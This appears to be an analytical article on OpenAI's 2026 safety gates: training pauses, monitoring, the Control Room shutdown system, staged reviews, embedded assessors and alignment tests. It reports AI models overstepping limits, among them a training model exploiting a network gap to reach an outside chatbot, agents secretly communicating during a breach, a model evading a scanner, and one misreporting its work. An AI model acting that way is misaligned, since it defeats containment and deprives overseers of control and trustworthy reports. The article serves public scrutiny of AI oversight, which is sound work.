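OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever its stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. The company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026). The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Software is far cheaper than human readers, but if total computing power is fixed, monitoring everything leaves room for about a sixth less work, which is enough for researchers to notice.

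Some of the skeptics whom 刘 cites complained that outsiders could not verify the security work. Others suspected that the slowdown was marketing, or a respectable excuse for training that was going badly. Investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth at the time, which made a slowdown awkward. But chief executive Sam Altman said a new model was still coming soon and the slowdown would affect later releases, so the company had not yet given up any sales.

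A real failure tested the new monitoring on September 20. During a task that involved searching for information, a model in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers.

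The problem had taken minutes to find but hours to stop, so OpenAI also built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Safety*, the company's list of safety announcements, dates the system, Control Room, to November 9. It cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output too. Control Room doesn't shorten the time a person takes to decide whether to give the order. But if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, software now stops the work without waiting for an order.

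### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out three stages for a model: research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Frontier models are trained without internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find gaps in the containment. OpenAI has good reason to be stricter here than with released products, because models in training haven't finished their safety training. Experiments can also be much larger than ordinary use, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and training involves huge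 numbers of actions that no person reads.

The next stage is staff use, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security limits, while others replay records of earlier staff sessions with Codex. Staff who use Codex must normally use an automatic reviewer, which sends risky-looking actions back to them for a decision.

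Before public release, the company runs more tests, including automated attacks, and publishes the results. It has outsiders test the most capable models. It also reviews the alerts from staff use as evidence for these release checks.

The document is less clear about who approves each step. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them. If the group reviews only some decisions, someone else must approve the rest, possibly a manager who wants the model to go ahead.

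OpenAI has refused at least one release. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The concerns were about whether the model stayed within what the user had authorized and how it reported back. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, finds it odd that people debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, welcomes the decision but wants independent oversight of such choices. OpenAI held the model back almost two months before publishing its three-stage account, so it already had a working release gate.

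### What OpenAI requires and what it hopes to require

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a gate within training, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", was still working on a framework, and doubted that it could soon make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

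The word "should" leaves OpenAI free to continue a run without the documents. The company has since indicated that it will stop training if the evidence falls short of its standard. That is firmer, but a run could still begin before anyone has settled how much evidence is enough. A model can now write a safety argument in minutes, so the argument will be worth little unless somebody with time and access tries to prove it wrong.

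OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors get a secure workspace on site, and the arrangements cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should help address the complaint that nobody outside OpenAI could verify the August security work.

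Working inside OpenAI lets assessors find things a safety report leaves out, but makes them depend on the company for access. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that outsiders can criticize a company harshly even when it has the right to block publication. OpenAI describes the four organizations as assessors, which suggests they can criticize a decision but not prevent it.

| Gate or check | What led to it | Who decides | Evidence | Can it stop work? |
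|---|---|---|---|---|
| August training pause | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating | Company leadership | Stronger containment, wider monitoring and, for the largest run, results from smaller ones | Yes, and it did |
| Pause from September 20 to October 1 | A model in training reached the internet | Apparently company leadership | The cause of the failure and new blocks at two layers | Yes, and it did |
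| Documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues | A "new era" of more capable models, in OpenAI's words | Not settled | Structured documents, ideally a safety case | Only if OpenAI makes it a firm rule |
| Review before staff use | The breach led OpenAI to tighten its requirements | Unclear, with possible review by the Safety Advisory Group | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor | Yes |
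| Review before release | An existing gate, also tightened after the breach | Executives, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | More tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and alerts from staff use | Yes, as with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Embedded assessors | No single incident named | The assessors report and OpenAI decides | Their own work inside the company | Probably not |

Both pauses have ended, although OpenAI could call another. OpenAI currently requires the reviews between stages but, like Anthropic, it can rewrite its own rules.

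### What the automated tests measure

The reviews depend heavily on tests of alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, sorts the methods into three groups and describes the limits of each. Fixed tests measure risks the company already knows about. Monitoring during training and staff use shows what models actually do, and simulated deployment is meant to approximate this in advance. In adversarial audits, investigators try to provoke misbehavior, as in Anthropic's automated behavioral audits.

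OpenAI discusses whether results from fixed tests carry over to real conditions and whether a model can tell that it is being tested. The first problem alone was serious for the long-running model, which did badly in real use mostly because its tasks lasted far longer than those in the tests. The model was also open about evading the scanner, so nothing suggests that it had behaved well in the tests just to pass them.

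Tests based on past failures are more realistic, but Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. OpenAI partly answers this concern by reporting that improvement on the tests it built from real incidents also led to safer behavior in actual use. However, the company gave no figures and had watched the improved model for only a few weeks.

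Baronchelli also warns that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that no test of a single agent would predict. OpenAI saw something like this in the Hugging Face breach, when agents found a way to communicate. Simulations with many agents would help, but they cost more, and there are too many possible groups to test them all.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness. OpenAI treats one measurement as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better tools or instructions may bring out more. Yet it also uses some tests to help rule out dangerous abilities, and a low score can do that only if the testers got the model to do its best. OpenAI has experts check the automated results and sometimes, sensibly, assumes the worst when it can't rule an ability out. It wasn't this cautious in July, when it underestimated the research model and left the monitoring off.

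### A resignation and a disputed reorganization

By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

Two pauses and a withheld model support the reply. But Robinson was criticizing the culture, and a company can stop work after a breach even if it ignores warnings before one. Robinson also worked close to the evidence, because writing the reports requires finding out what the tests showed and agreeing with colleagues on how to describe it. This is one person's judgment, and other staff may disagree. Still, Robinson left while OpenAI was adding safeguards faster than ever.

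OpenAI offers staff one way to object openly. Any employee can propose that the company publish a safety incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This covers failures that have already happened, but an employee who thinks a model isn't ready needs someone with the power to delay it.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes the company's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company said it had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

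In both accounts, different people are in charge of different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. Constantin worries that no single team now considers all the dangers together. This may be unfair to Jain, whose job would be to do that. But the July breach combined hacking skill with persistence and a readiness to ignore limits, and a specialist in any one of these could easily have underestimated the combination.

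### Incidents or cheaper review?

The timing mostly suggests that OpenAI added the new gates because of incidents. OpenAI had made automated testing part of its policy by April 2025, and for the next sixteen months the best-known complaint was that it tested too quickly. The August announcement came about six weeks after the company began responding to the Hugging Face breach, and the second pause began the same day as the failure that caused it. OpenAI also cites incidents in its explanations and doesn't mention the falling cost of review.

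OpenAI's explanations deserve some caution, because a company would naturally blame a breach that everyone has heard about. Altman told reporters that no single event was decisive, and that researchers had seen various signs of misalignment while abilities grew faster than they expected. Better models were therefore a separate reason for new safeguards, and Astra's Critical rating would have required them even if no model had ever escaped.

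Cheaper automated review explains the form of OpenAI's new checks better than their timing. OpenAI could require monitoring of everything because software reads the material. With only human reviewers, it would have had to check small samples or train far less.

Cheap review also finds incidents. Without monitoring, OpenAI might never have noticed the questions to the outside chatbot in September, and would have had no reason for its eleven-day pause. As it extends its monitoring, it will probably find more failures even if its models behave no worse. The executives who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group will then have to decide more often whether a failure is serious enough to stop training, and OpenAI will lose time to its competitors with each pause.
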